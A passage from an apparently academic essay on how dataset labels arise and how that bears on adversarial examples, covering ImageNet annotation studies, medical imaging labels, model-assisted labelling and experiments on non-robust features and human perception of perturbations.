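ImageNet's workers only had to say whether a picture contained a certain kind of object. To test how much this affected the labels, Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 pictures and combined each one's ImageNet label with the top predictions of ten networks, which gave about 14 possible labels per picture. They then asked workers about each label separately, as ImageNet's makers had done. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's. Workers sometimes accepted as many as ten labels for a picture in which they saw only one object.

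Next, the researchers showed a new group of workers the most popular labels for each picture together and asked them to choose the main object. These workers chose far fewer labels, and their choice matched ImageNet's label for only about 80% of the pictures. Both tasks used the same pictures, so the difference must come mostly from the question the workers were asked. The 40% figure may be higher than it would be for randomly chosen wrong labels, because the networks had suggested plausible ones.

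Proposing a class to annotators also makes them more likely to choose it. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2023) compared annotators' answers on four sets of images, with and without a proposed class.

| Images | Chose the class without a proposal | Chose the class when it was proposed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | 78.6% |
| Turkeys | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| Plankton | 86.2% | 91.9% |
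| Mouse bone | 73.2% | 85.0% |

They found that a simple formula describes the effect well. If P is the share of annotators who would choose a class without a proposal, the share who accept it as a proposal is:

A = δ + (u − δ) × P

Here u is a number close to 1, and δ measures how readily annotators accept even an unlikely proposal. In their user study, δ was about 0.10 for CIFAR-10 and 0.36 for the mouse bone images. If u is 0.99 and 20% of annotators would choose a class by themselves, 28% would accept it when it is proposed for a CIFAR-10 image, and 49% when it is proposed for a mouse bone image. Proposals have the largest effect on unlikely classes, which annotators are supposed to reject.

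*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) suggests that this bias arises because clear cases are more common than ambiguous ones, so annotators may get into a rhythm of accepting proposals or lose concentration. We cannot measure the effect in the original ImageNet votes, because every worker knew which class to look for.

Instructions to annotators can determine whether a patch of pixels affects the labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a team of seven trained annotators. At first they asked for every object that belonged to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators zoomed in and labelled things only a few dozen pixels across, such as a sock in a picture of a fountain, which they could recognise only from context. The labels came to depend on how hard each annotator looked, so the researchers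 changed the rule to include only objects that stand out at first sight. Erasing the sock would have changed the labels under the first rule but not the second, so the sock was a causal feature only under the first.

According to the new labels, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the pictures need more than one label, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the classes. Earlier relabelling projects found that 11% to 22% of pictures needed several labels. The original check of 1,500 images suggested an error rate of only 0.3%. Part of the gap between 0.3% and 12% probably comes from the questions people were asked, since a person asked only whether a picture shows a certain snake may not think of a similar species.

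Volkov and colleagues changed the label on one snake photograph from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The sidewinder is an American species that looks almost the same to non-experts, so the new label relied on where the photograph came from as well as on what it showed.

Networks trained on ImageNet seem to have learned some quirks of the original labeling procedure. When Volkov and colleagues replaced the old labels with the new ones, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that also accepts images, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while the best ImageNet-trained network stayed at about 91.4%. The new scoring accepts any correct label when a picture has several, which should raise every model's accuracy. If so, the best network's gains must have been roughly offset by losses on pictures where its answer matched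 an original label that the new annotators rejected.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) had reported a similar result with a different set of new labels, collected by a more careful procedure than the original ones. Recent networks had improved less when scored against these new labels than against the originals. The original labels were also no longer the best predictors of what annotators said under the new procedure.

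### Medical labels and the editing test

Hospitals often record both what a doctor saw in an image and what a laboratory found. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) uses the editing test to separate labels that depend on the image from those that do not.

Radiologists who outline a brain tumour on a scan follow what they see, so moving the tumour's visible edge would move the outline. Doctors who judge from an image whether a skin lesion is benign, suspicious or malignant also rely on what they see, so changing the lesion's appearance in the image can change the label. But a biopsy result comes from examining the tissue itself, so changing the photograph can't affect it.

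Other labels are harder to classify. Castro and colleagues point out that the conclusions in a radiology report may depend on blood tests or other results as well as the image, and that these can matter more than the image. If diagnoses are extracted from thousands of reports, some would change if the scan were edited and others would not, and the dataset may not show which.

| Label | What editing the image first could do | What else could affect the label |
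|---|---|---|
| Outline of a tumour | Change the outline | The radiologist may know the diagnosis |
| Visual grading of a skin lesion | Change the grade | The doctor may know the patient's history |
| Biopsy result | Nothing | The tissue determines the result |
| Diagnosis from a radiology report | Sometimes change the diagnosis | Blood tests and other results |
| ImageNet class | Remove the picture from the dataset | The search word |

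Even a label that passes the editing test can be confounded. Castro and colleagues note that the radiologists who outline a tumour may already know its type and stage. The outline is still an effect of the image, but the disease affects it in two ways, through the scan and through the patient's records. For example, radiologists might draw wider outlines around a type of tumour that they know tends to spread. If that type also leaves a faint trace in the scan, a network could use the trace to predict wider outlines, even if no radiologist has noticed it.

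Doctors can also influence which lesions have biopsy results. They refer a patient for a biopsy only if the lesion looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsy results does not represent skin lesions in general. If a lesion were made to look harmless before the referral, it might not be biopsied, but a biopsy would still give the same result. As with ImageNet, the image affects whether there is a label but does not determine what the label is.

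Altering an image also affects the two kinds of label differently. If someone perturbs a photograph of a skin lesion, the biopsy result still applies, whatever the change looks like to a person, because the patient's tissue has not changed. Keeping a visual grade requires assuming that a grader would give the altered photograph the same grade.

### Patterns that doctors do not see

Neural networks can often tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray. Specialists generally cannot do either by looking at the image.

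The label for sex comes from the patient's records, so a plausible diagram is:

image ← eye ← sex → record

Editing the photograph would not change the record, so no feature of the photograph is causal by the editing test. Eye doctors don't use the pattern when they look at the image either. But the pattern is probably there because men's and women's eyes differ slightly on average. If so, it is an effect of what the network is supposed to predict, and it should remain useful for new patients whose eyes differ in the same way. A feature can therefore be closely connected with the target even if people don't use it when they look at the image.

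Other patterns that doctors ignore are connected with the target only by accident. *A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis* (Vlontzos, Rueckert and Kainz, 2022) cites a study of networks that seemed to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays but were actually using signs of which hospital had taken the image and of the patient's ethnicity. Suppose one hospital supplied 90% of the X-rays with COVID-19 and another supplied 90% of those without it. A network that only recognised the hospital would be right 90% of the time but useless at a third hospital.

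The editing test cannot distinguish the pattern in the retina from the hospital's mark, because removing either from the finished image would leave the patient's record unchanged. To tell them apart, someone would have to intervene before the image is taken, for example by photographing the same patient with another hospital's equipment. The hospital's mark would change, but a pattern that comes from the patient's eye should remain.

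Self-reported race is more difficult because it could be associated with an X-ray in several ways. The image might reflect average differences between patients' bodies, differences in which hospitals people attend, or differences in which machines those hospitals use. A network's accuracy alone does not show which of these it relies on. Even accurate predictions at a new hospital would not rule out reliance on machine differences, because the same kinds of machine may serve the same groups of patients there.

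These labels are also a problem for definitions of adversarial examples that refer to human judgment. An eye doctor asked to judge sex from a retinal photograph can only guess, both before and after the image is perturbed. The patient's record still gives the correct answer, so we can say that the network is wrong, but we can't explain its error by how it differs from human perception.

The pattern may also be a non-robust feature, even though it reflects a real difference between people. Adversarial training would then make the network rely less on good evidence, which may be part of why it made Mouton and colleagues' medical networks less accurate.

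Ordinary photographs can pose a milder version of the same problem. Most annotators cannot tell similar terriers apart, but a breeder may be able to, and the dogs differ whether or not anyone notices. If "non-causal" means "not used by the annotators", it includes these differences as well as meaningless patterns that happen to accompany a search word.

### Labels that models make or filter

Models now do some of the work that annotators did for ImageNet. LAION-400M pairs images with text that people had written, and its makers used CLIP to check whether each image fitted its text. CLIP converts the image and the text into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The makers dropped every pair with a similarity below 0.3.

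So a feature no person uses can affect whether a picture is in the dataset. Suppose an image and its caption have a similarity of 0.31, and a tiny perturbation to the image lowers this to 0.29. LAION would then exclude the pair, although anyone would say the caption fits the altered image just as well. This example is realistic because the original CLIP is easy to fool with small perturbations.

The filter also complicates Shirali and Hardt's comparison. Their diagram for LAIONet has no arrow from the image to its selection, because they selected images using only the text. But CLIP had already filtered the images by comparing each one with its text. Selection for LAIONet therefore depended partly on the images themselves, although LAIONet's greater variety suggests that CLIP's filter was less restrictive than ImageNet's voting.

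In other cases, a model assigns the labels. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* describes a project that relabelled ImageNet's training set with EfficientNet-L2, a network trained on another large image collection. The network gave a picture several labels when necessary and recorded which part of the picture each label applied to.

A label of this kind is calculated from the pixels, so any feature that changes the labelling network's output is a causal feature of the label, including textures too faint for people to see. Suppose an adversarial perturbation changes EfficientNet-L2's output from "panda" to "gibbon". Rerunning the labelling process would give the altered picture the label "gibbon", so the inherited label "panda" would be wrong. A second network that also output "gibbon" would have predicted the label correctly, and its output would be a mistake only by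 some other standard, such as the label a person would give.

Volkov and colleagues warn about a related problem in newer tests of models that handle both images and text. Some of these tests use labels generated by the same models being tested, so a high score may show only that a model's answers match the labelling model's training data.

Many current projects combine people and models. Volkov and colleagues consider this the best method available for a dataset of ImageNet's size, and report that a language model alone does better than annotators without substantial training or expertise. Their annotators saw boxes that one model had drawn around possible objects, along with the 20 classes that another model ranked most likely. The annotators could ignore these suggestions, but the researchers acknowledge that the suggestions may have nudged them towards certain labels.

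*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) looked at pictures for which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, disagreed with the labels from an earlier round of the same project. Annotators reviewed each picture together with the competing labels, without knowing which came from a person and which from a model. In about half of these cases, they adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own. Because they did not know the source, they were not simply deferring to a machine. But the experiment does not show how often they would have thought of the new label without seeing it, so we cannot tell how much of the change was correction and how much was suggestion.

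When annotators see a model's suggestions, the image can affect their answers in two ways:

image → annotator's answer

image → model → suggestion → annotator's answer

A perturbation that nobody can see may therefore change the labels people give, by changing the class the model proposes to them. In the formula of Schmarje and colleagues, proposing an unlikely class for a picture of mouse bone raises that class's share of the answers from 20% to 49%.

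## Experiments on networks whose training labels no annotator assigned

In an ordinary dataset, the features people use to label images and the features that merely accompany them usually predict the same label, so a network's accuracy doesn't show which it has learned. Researchers can separate the two by assigning training labels themselves, regardless of what each picture looks like, and then testing the trained network on ordinary pictures.

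### Labels that match the perturbation

Ilyas and colleagues began their relabelling experiment with a network trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way. For each training picture, they chose a target class, altered the picture slightly so that the network would assign it to that class, and made the target class its new label. For example, a photograph of a dog might get the label "frog". It would still look like a dog to a person, and only the alteration would connect it to the new label. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with their original labels.

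The experiments limited the total size of each perturbation instead of the change to each colour value. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the squared changes to a CIFAR-10 picture could add up to at most 0.25. Spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values, this is a change of about 0.009 to each, or a little over two steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

One version of the experiment drew each target class at random. The other always used the next class in the list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every cat "deer". Both versions were also repeated on a subset of ImageNet with nine groups of animals.

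| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results are harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 original classes in the nine groups are dogs. If the test pictures have the same proportions, a network that always predicted "dog" would be right 58% of the time.

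The 43.7% accuracy is the most surprising result. In that training set, everything a person would recognise in a picture goes with the wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible animals would label ordinary dogs as frogs and get almost everything wrong. To label dogs correctly, the trained network must have learned from the perturbations.

The causal order in these training sets is the reverse of annotation:

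target class → perturbation → altered picture ← original picture

The target class is the label, so the label exists before the pattern that goes with it. By the editing test, no feature of the altered picture causes its training label, since the researchers would have kept the label whatever the picture looked like. An annotator would also reject nearly all of the labels. (In the random version, about one in ten matches the original class by chance.)

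The test labels, however, are ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, which students checked by looking at the pictures. The experiment therefore shows that patterns people seem not to use can predict labels that people accept. These patterns must also occur in unaltered photographs, or learning them would not have helped on the test.

The network's accuracy does not show that the patterns cause those labels. In the earlier example, an annotator sorts cats and dogs by shape alone, and fur matches shape in 95% of pictures. If someone gave cat shapes the fur of dogs and labelled them "dog", and did the reverse with dog shapes, a new network could learn to go by the fur. It would then classify 95% of ordinary pictures correctly, although fur has no effect on the annotator's answers. The result would be much the same if the annotator did pay some attention to fur, so we cannot use the network's accuracy to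 determine whether fur affects the labels. Ilyas and colleagues also did not ask anyone to label the altered pictures.

### Faint traces of visible features

A perturbation can also contain faint traces of features that people do use. Engstrom and colleagues explain this with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can change by at most 0.1. The feature is robust because such a small change cannot make a cat's value look like a dog's.

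With random target classes, the feature starts out unrelated to the new labels. The attack then raises it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "dog". If the labels are also +1 and −1, the average product of feature and label rises from 0 to 0.1. A network could learn from this association, which is weak but in the right direction. If every cat is instead labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the average product starts at −1 and the attack only raises it to −0.9, so the feature is still associated with the wrong class.

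Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a classifier could learn from such traces. He took ten features from a simple robust classifier for CIFAR-10 and trained a new classifier that could use only those ten. With random target classes, it reached 23.5% on ordinary test pictures, well above chance. When the target was always the next class, it reached 6.81%, below chance. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which is the ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%, so the traces could explain a larger share of it than he indicates. More complex robust features might reveal still more leakage.

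The 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the 63.3%, even though it is lower. Engstrom and colleagues say they designed the version with the next class partly to rule out this kind of leakage.

### Perturbations that teach a network nothing useful

The usual attack changes a picture step by step to make the target class more likely. As Nakkiran (2019) points out in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, this may add real signs of the target class. For example, planes often appear against the sky, so an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer.

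To avoid adding such signs, he trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10 and looked for perturbations that fooled the first network but not the others. Each step reduced the sum of two losses:

loss of the first network for the target class + average loss of the other ten for the original class

He then repeated the experiment in which the target is always the next class in the list. The table gives his results with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the altered pictures assigned ordinary test pictures to their correct class, and how often it assigned them to the next class. A network that had learned from the visible object would choose the next class.

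| Attack | Altered pictures that also fool a newly trained network | Correct class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Both attacks fooled the first network almost every time, but a new network learned much about the correct classes only from the usual attack. Engstrom and colleagues see this as support for their view that perturbations carry over between networks because they contain useful features.

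The first row also qualifies their account. They say that networks trained on their version of this dataset learned the link between perturbation and label better than the link between visible object and label. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with the usual attack, networks learned the link with the visible object better, by 40.4% to 23.7%. When he instead limited the total size of the perturbation, and allowed one five times as large as theirs, networks learned the link with the perturbation better, by 33.2% to 27.3%. Which link a network learns better seems to depend on how the researchers make the perturbations.

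Nakkiran also created a problem in which a network became vulnerable although the data contained no non-robust features to learn. The pictures were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule based on overall brightness would withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. But a change of 0.01 was then enough to reverse its answer for almost every test picture. To fit a wrongly labelled picture, the network had to give opposite answers to two nearly identical pictures. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data.

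*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* calls it an "unavoidable conclusion" that the features behind this weakness are not just noise in a particular training set. That seems right for the perturbations of Ilyas and colleagues, but not for the black and white squares, where the weakness came from memorising errors. Since real annotators also make errors, both causes could operate in the same network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so that the features overlap.

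A training set could also mislead a network even if an annotator checked every label and found it correct. Nakkiran reasons that if someone perturbed every picture towards the next class but kept its original label, a new network would learn to connect signs of frogs with the label "dog", and signs of dogs with the label "deer". Going by the original 43.7%, it would make mistakes of this kind, such as calling ordinary dogs deer, nearly half the time.

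### Learning from a network's mistakes

Researchers can get a similar result without perturbing any pictures. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) describes a network trained only briefly on CIFAR-10, reaching 63.1% accuracy on the test pictures. Wallace had it label all 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on those pictures, with the wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

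Engstrom and colleagues suggest how a network can learn something useful from another network's mistakes. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such labels can learn the same association, which is wrong for the horse but helps identify many real frogs.

In this experiment the label does depend on the picture:

picture → first network → label

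Editing the grass before the first network labeled the picture could have changed the label, so green is a causal feature of the label here. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, the pattern was an effect of the label. In both cases, the new networks learned patterns that predict ordinary labels, but the training pictures and labels contained no information about whether the pattern caused the label or the label caused the pattern.

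Wallace interprets both experiments as indirect copying, in which the labels carry information about the network that helped to make them. He also trained a network on handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing with these labels, reached 91% accuracy on real digits. This interpretation helps explain how the original annotations affected a network that never received them. In the two CIFAR-10 experiments, the first network learned from the dataset's ordinary labels, and its perturbations or mistakes passed on part of what it had learned.

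Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant this kind of copying, since a new network could not become accurate by copying useless features. They add that ordinary training also copies features from the people who labelled the dataset. The comparison is apt, but a network can copy people's answers without copying how they reached them, as the example with fur and shape shows.

### Patterns that help only with some kinds of training

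A feature that helps a network predict labels may be of little use for anything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, using another kind of dataset that Ilyas and colleagues had devised. The method for making it starts with a picture of, say, a cat and a different image chosen at random. It adjusts the random image until a trained network's internal representation of it closely matches that of the cat picture, then labels the result "cat".

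With an adversarially trained network, the adjusted image comes to resemble a cat, whereas with an ordinarily trained network it still looks more like the image it started from. In the original experiment on CIFAR-10, a new network trained on images of the ordinary-network kind, which a person would consider mislabelled, still reached 87.7% accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Li and colleagues trained networks on both kinds of image in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, networks learned from pictures alone, by matching two altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, or removing added noise. The researchers then used labels to train a simple classifier on what each network had learned. The table gives each method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a share of its accuracy when trained on ordinary pictures.

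| How the network learned | Images made with a robust network | Images made with an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting labels | 88% | 91% |
| Recognising altered versions | 79% | 43% |
| Filling in hidden patches | 90% | 31% |
| Removing noise | 83% | 51% |

On a harder dataset with 200 classes, the images made with an ordinary network retained 65% of the accuracy when the network learned by predicting labels, but at most 14% with the other methods. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular kind of training, not "real" features.

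The top row still shows that the patterns predict labels very well, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues meant by a useful feature. The other rows show that the patterns contribute little when a network learns the general structure of pictures. This may help explain why people would not use them, because people learn to see from much more than category names. But the comparison is not entirely even, because the ordinary network that supplied the patterns had learned by predicting labels, so the patterns were suited to that task. In addition, the non-robust images that Li and colleagues show as examples look like noise, and learning to fill in patches of noise prepares a network poorly for photographs.

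Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary training on images made with a robust network produced a network that was itself fairly robust, with 48% accuracy under small perturbations and 22% under larger ones. Li and colleagues used a stronger set of attacks and found that networks trained on these images have little robustness. If they are right, removing non-robust features from a dataset protects a network less than the original experiment suggested.

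### Colour that comes from the label

The best-known test of methods that are meant to ignore non-causal features also uses constructed labels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* introduced Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The researchers made it in three steps:

1. Give each digit from 0 to 4 the label 0, and each digit from 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Switch the label to the other value 25% of the time.
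3. Colour the digit green if the label is now 0 and red if it is 1, but use the wrong colour in a fixed share of cases.

The wrong colour appears in 20% of one training set, 10% of another and 90% of the test set. A network that uses only colour will therefore be right about 85% of the time in training but only 10% of the time on the test. One that uses only the digit will be right 75% of the time on all three sets, because a quarter of the labels don't match the digit.

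| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant training | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Networks trained in the ordinary way relied mostly on colour. Invariant training, the paper's own method, looks for a representation of the images for which the same prediction rule is best in every training set. The best prediction from colour differs between the two sets, because a red digit has the label 1 about 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The best prediction from the digit is right 75% of the time in both.

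To apply this idea, the researchers penalise a network if multiplying its score by some number would improve its predictions in one of the training sets. The quantity to minimise is:

Σ [ R(Φ) + λ × (slope of R(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The sum runs over the training sets. Φ is the network's score, R is its average loss on a set, w is the multiplier, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The score is usually the logarithm of the odds. For colour, the ideal score is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in one set and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the other, so no single score suits both and the penalty cannot be zero. For the digit, it is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both. The method needs at least two training sets and a record of which pictures belong to each, because merging the sets would remove the difference in colour's ideal score that the penalty depends on.

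As a model of human labelling, Colored MNIST has the causal order wrong. In outline it is:

digit → label → colour

The finished picture shows both the digit and the colour. Annotators do not normally change a picture after labelling it. The closest real case might be a doctor diagnosing a scan and then marking it with a pen.

The order matters because it lets the colour reveal the labelling errors. When step 2 switches a label, the colour usually follows the switched label, so it contains information about the label that the digit does not. Suppose instead that the colour depends on the digit, with the same percentages, and that an annotator then reads the digit and gives the wrong label 25% of the time, whatever its colour:

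colour ← digit → label

| What a network goes by | Colour follows the label: training, test | Colour follows the digit: training, test |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 75%, 75% | 75%, 75% |
| Colour | 85%, 10% | 67.5%, 30% |

In the annotator's version, colour still predicts the label, but less well than the digit does, and it adds nothing once the digit is known. Colour would therefore help a network only if it had trouble reading the digits, as with the network that recognised fur more reliably than shape.

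So Colored MNIST differs from the annotation problem Eric describes in the paper's closing dialogue. Success on it is evidence that a method can discard an unstable pattern, but not that it can find the features annotators use.

### Visible backgrounds and faint patterns

The colour in Colored MNIST is easy to see, and a change of 8/255 is too small to turn a red digit green. A network that relies on colour will fail when the link between colour and label changes, but an attacker limited to small perturbations cannot exploit that link. The same is often true of backgrounds, since an invisible change cannot turn a beach into a pasture.

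These are different ways for a feature to fail, and the word "non-causal" covers both. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| | Survives small perturbations | Does not survive them |
|---|---|---|
| Still predicts the label in pictures from elsewhere | The animal's overall shape | Fine detail in its fur |
| Stops predicting the label in pictures from elsewhere | A green pasture | Faint noise from one camera |

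*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* shows that making a network more robust to adversarial attacks can make it less robust to natural distribution shifts. The paper compares 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with ordinary networks. The adversarially trained networks mostly depended more on backgrounds, though they should have depended on them less if adversarial training taught networks to use only causal features.

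One test put objects on new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same class or from pictures of any class. Switching from matching to random backgrounds lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 9.7% and that of one adversarially trained network by 18.9%. Another test trained networks to tell land birds from water birds, using pictures in which 95% of the birds appeared on the expected background. Compared with ordinary networks, unexpected backgrounds lowered accuracy more in every network trained against perturbations of limited total size, and in 60% of those trained against perturbations with a limit on the change to each colour value.

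The paper explains the difference between the two limits with a simple model that adds up weighted features. Suppose a score is equal to one feature, and an attacker can make changes of total size ε, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. The attacker puts everything into that feature and moves the score by ε. Now suppose that the score is half of that feature plus half of a background feature that usually has the same value. The attacker has to divide the same budget between them, and can move the score by only:

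ε × √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 × ε

Using the background has made the score harder to change. But if the limit applies to each feature separately, the attacker can change both by ε, which moves the score by 0.5ε + 0.5ε = ε, so the background offers no protection. Under this limit, the background helps only if its values vary more widely than the other feature's, because the same ε is then proportionally smaller. With values three times as large, the background needs only a third of the weight, and the score moves by 0.5ε + 0.17ε = 0.67ε.

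The paper's experiment with tinted CIFAR-10 pictures fits this account. The researchers slightly raised all the red values in most pictures from five classes and all the green values in most pictures from the other five. A stronger link between tint and class raised the networks' accuracy on untouched pictures, and raised their accuracy under attack by up to four times as much. The example is artificial, and the researchers allow that other spurious features may well cause vulnerability. They also note that the features they studied may differ from those that earlier researchers blamed.

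### Small pieces of larger patterns

A faint pattern may also be a small part of something people do use, as whiskers are part of a cat's face. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* tests whether ordinary networks use such entangled patterns or respond only to accidental patterns in the dataset.

The researchers trained networks on relabelled pictures like those of Ilyas and colleagues, so that only non-robust features pointed to the right class. They then tested the networks on pictures adjusted to contain only features used by a robust network. If the two sets of features did not overlap, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

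With random target classes, the networks reached 21% to 23% on the adjusted CIFAR-10 pictures, where guessing gives 10%. Faint traces of robust features in the training pictures could explain some of this, so the researchers also used a version in which each class always had the same wrong label, making robust features count against the right answer. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 14%, only slightly above chance. On a nine-class part of ImageNet, it was 22% to 24%, where guessing gives 11%. These results suggest that some non-robust features overlap with robust ones, but the effect remaining on CIFAR-10 after this control is small. The results do not rule out other non-robust features that are accidents of the dataset.

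Further evidence comes from the features that different networks share. An ordinary network correctly classified 58% of pictures that the researchers had adjusted to match the features of another ordinary network, and 80% when they had used a slightly robust network instead. Perturbations made for slightly robust networks were also much better at making other networks give a particular wrong answer. So shared features seem closer to robust ones than the patterns peculiar to each network are.

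Entanglement makes it harder to say whether a feature is causal. Suppose an annotator answers "cat" whenever a picture contains at least 10 of 20 small signs of a cat, and a clear photograph contains all 20. Removing any one sign doesn't change the answer, so if we edited out each sign on its own, we would conclude that none of them is causal. But removing 11 together would change the answer, and in a poor photograph with exactly 10 signs, removing just one would change it.

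A network that gives most of its weight to two of the signs is easy to fool, because an attacker only has to remove those two. The annotator's answer to the clear photograph stays the same, as the definition of an adversarial example requires. The network relied too heavily on signs that the annotator also uses. Calling them "non-causal" would group them with a green pasture or the noise of a particular camera, which don't affect this annotator's answer in any photograph.

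## Experiments on what human viewers respond to

Training a network on relabelled pictures can show which patterns predict labels, but not which patterns change a person's answer. Finding that out requires altering pictures and showing them to people. Chalupka and colleagues did this with handwritten digits to improve a network. Other researchers have since done it with photographs to learn about the viewers.

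### A glimpse of a cat

People rarely misname a clear photograph of a cat, so a slight push towards "dog" would not show up in their answers. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* avoids this problem by showing pictures so briefly that people make mistakes. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of random black-and-white patterns to interrupt further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage.

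The researchers made each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, because a pattern that fools many networks seemed more likely to affect people too. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, four times the usual limit on CIFAR-10, and people could see them on the screen.

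Any visible disturbance might make a glimpsed picture harder to recognise, so the researchers used the same perturbation turned upside down as a control. The flipped perturbation is just as large, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of the pictures. People made more mistakes with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report the same experiment again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimate the average difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect did not appear in everyone; in the sessions with cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the original perturbation.

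In another test, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, people saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", this time by up to 40, and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, though the bias was clear only when they answered quickly. The perturbation therefore seems to contain some sign of the targeted class, as well as making the picture harder to see.

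Viewers with unlimited time generally still named the original class. The researchers treat these unhurried answers as correct, so a viewer who glimpsed an altered picture of a cat and answered "dog" made a mistake. By the editing test, though, the perturbation changed a causal feature for the hurried viewer and perhaps not for the unhurried one. Labels given at a glance could therefore have different causal features from labels that the same people gave the same pictures at leisure.

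The researchers suggest two possible reasons why unhurried viewers were not fooled. Feedback connections in the brain, which their networks lack, may make people more robust when they have time to look. Or unhurried people may be just as easy to fool, but with perturbations that such networks cannot find.

### Comparing two versions of an omelette

Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time but changed the question. They showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, for instance, a cat. If the photograph was of an omelette, the omelette appeared in both versions and gave people no reason to prefer either one, so a weak influence from the perturbation could affect their choice.

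The changes ranged from 2 to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, which includes the usual limit of 8. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments, which ruled out different explanations:

- One version of a cat picture made networks more confident that it showed a cat, and the other made them less confident. The question was natural, but people might simply have preferred the sharper picture.
- One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped from left to right. The two perturbations were equally large, though one might still have been easier to see.
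- One version had a perturbation towards one class, such as "cat", and the other towards a different class, such as "truck". People's choices changed with the class they were asked about, so they were not just choosing the cleaner picture.

On average, people chose the version the networks predicted about 53% to 57% of the time, depending on the experiment. The effect grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was detectable even at a size of 2. At that size, people in the third experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations made it 85.3% of the time.

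Unlike typical attacks on a single network, these perturbations were made to fool six networks at once, even when the picture was rotated, shrunk or moved. This probably favours broader patterns over the peculiarities of one network. In a further experiment, the researchers showed people two perturbations towards the same class, each made with a different type of network, and people preferred those from one type about 60% of the time. The preferred perturbations contained more edges, and this difference was weakly related to people's choices on individual pairs. Faint outlines, which people also use to recognise ordinary objects, may therefore explain at least part of the preference.

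### From a biased choice to a changed label

When people compare two versions of an omelette picture, both look about equally like an omelette, so a faint sign of a cat can affect their choice, but when they label a single picture, that sign is weak next to the obvious evidence for an omelette. A choice of 52% in the comparison task therefore does not mean that 2% of people would label the omelette "cat".

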